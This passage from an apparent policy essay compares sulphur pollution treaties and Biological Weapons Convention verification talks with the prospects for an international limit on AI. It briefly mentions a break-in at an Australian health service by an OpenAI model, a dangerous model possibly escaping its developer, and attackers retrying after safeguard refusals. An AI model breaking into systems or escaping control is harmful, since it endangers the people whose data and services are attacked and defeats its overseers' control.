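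The United States also worried about revealing secrets. It had the most extensive biological defence programme of any country at the talks, and declaring all of it would have shown others how the country protected itself. Companies worried too, because a factory's capacity could reveal the size of the company's market, and its layout could reveal how the company kept costs down. Mahley thought that visits would put these secrets at risk at legitimate sites, with almost no chance of exposing an illicit one.

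The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the draft, had argued that the draft's confidentiality rules placed no undue burden on the United States. The two earlier trial inspections support that view for commercial secrets, but they are weaker evidence about military secrets because neither took place in a military laboratory.

The talks might have failed even without the American decision. Some countries wanted to end existing export controls on biological materials and equipment once the protocol took effect, which Washington considered unacceptable. Mahley also doubted that the US Senate would approve the text. In 2010 he called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" for the negotiators, because so many of them had used it as a model (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

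Whitehair and Brugger reported that negotiations collapsed that summer. Members did not hold formal talks on verification again for about two decades. In 2022 they created a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) says members must adopt its conclusions by consensus, so a single country can block them. A conference of all members would then decide on any further action.

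### Cost, secrets, visible harm and a duty to review

The two cases differ on four points that bear on the prospects for a mutual limit on AI.

| Condition | Sulphur | Biological weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the limit | Modest for many countries | Low for countries without weapons programmes | Potentially very high for the leaders |
| Secrets exposed by checking | Few | Many | Many |
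| Harm visible across borders | Yes, and traceable | Rarely, before an attack | Sometimes |
| Duty to revisit the limit | Yes, from 1985 | Regular reviews, but no duty to add checks | None between governments |

Sulphur dioxide is waste, so a power company can remove it and still sell the same electricity. With AI, the dangerous ability is often part of what customers pay for. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Safeguards are the closest AI equivalent to the equipment that removes sulphur from a power station's chimney gases. The share of harmful requests that OpenAI's Astra model refused in the company's own test was about the same as the share of sulphur this equipment removes, but an attacker can try again after a refusal. Better safeguards might make an agreement easier to reach, but an agreement to use them would not limit capabilities.

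The sulphur agreements also avoided most of the problem of secrecy. The Soviet Union could keep the location of its factories secret because other countries could measure the pollution that reached them. Outsiders can't measure anything comparable from a biological laboratory or an AI company, so inspectors have to go inside, where they may see things unrelated to the agreement. In one respect AI is easier to monitor than biology, because developers train the strongest models in a few very large data centres, while Mahley was worried about thousands of ordinary laboratories. A count of each country's chips could give rivals useful information without revealing everything, a little like the Soviet national total.

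The harm from acid rain was visible and could be traced to the countries that caused it. West Germany acted when its own forests seemed to be dying, and EMEP could calculate how much of a country's sulphur came from each of its neighbours. Some harm from AI is visible too, such as the break-in at an Australian health service by an OpenAI model. But nobody can calculate what share of the world's AI-enabled attacks comes from models built in each country. A dangerous model that stays inside a company is more like a secret weapons laboratory, because other countries may see no harm until someone uses the model or it escapes.

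The duty to revisit limits came later than the joint measurements. The 1979 convention contained no plan for future cuts, but members of the 1985 protocol committed to studying whether more were needed (Ecolex). Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, trace the 1994 agreement to negotiations under that earlier protocol. The 1994 agreement went further by requiring members to recalculate the best division of cuts at regular intervals, finish a first review in 1997 and, depending on the result, start new negotiations within a year.

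In 1999 governments agreed ceilings for four pollutants in the Gothenburg Protocol. They are now revising it with help from GAINS, the successor to RAINS. Their modelling task force confirmed in April 2026 that GAINS was still suitable for this (TFIAM's *Chairs report*, 2026). A duty to review helps explain why better measurements kept leading to later negotiations, but it can't explain why governments accepted their first limit on sulphur, because they accepted the limit and the duty together.

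Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also hold regular review conferences, one of which created VEREX, but they can reject any checks the experts suggest. The AI Network's members have no shared limit to revisit, so a better test doesn't oblige them to negotiate. If governments accepted even a weak limit on AI, a review clause like the one from 1994 would make their joint tests matter much more.
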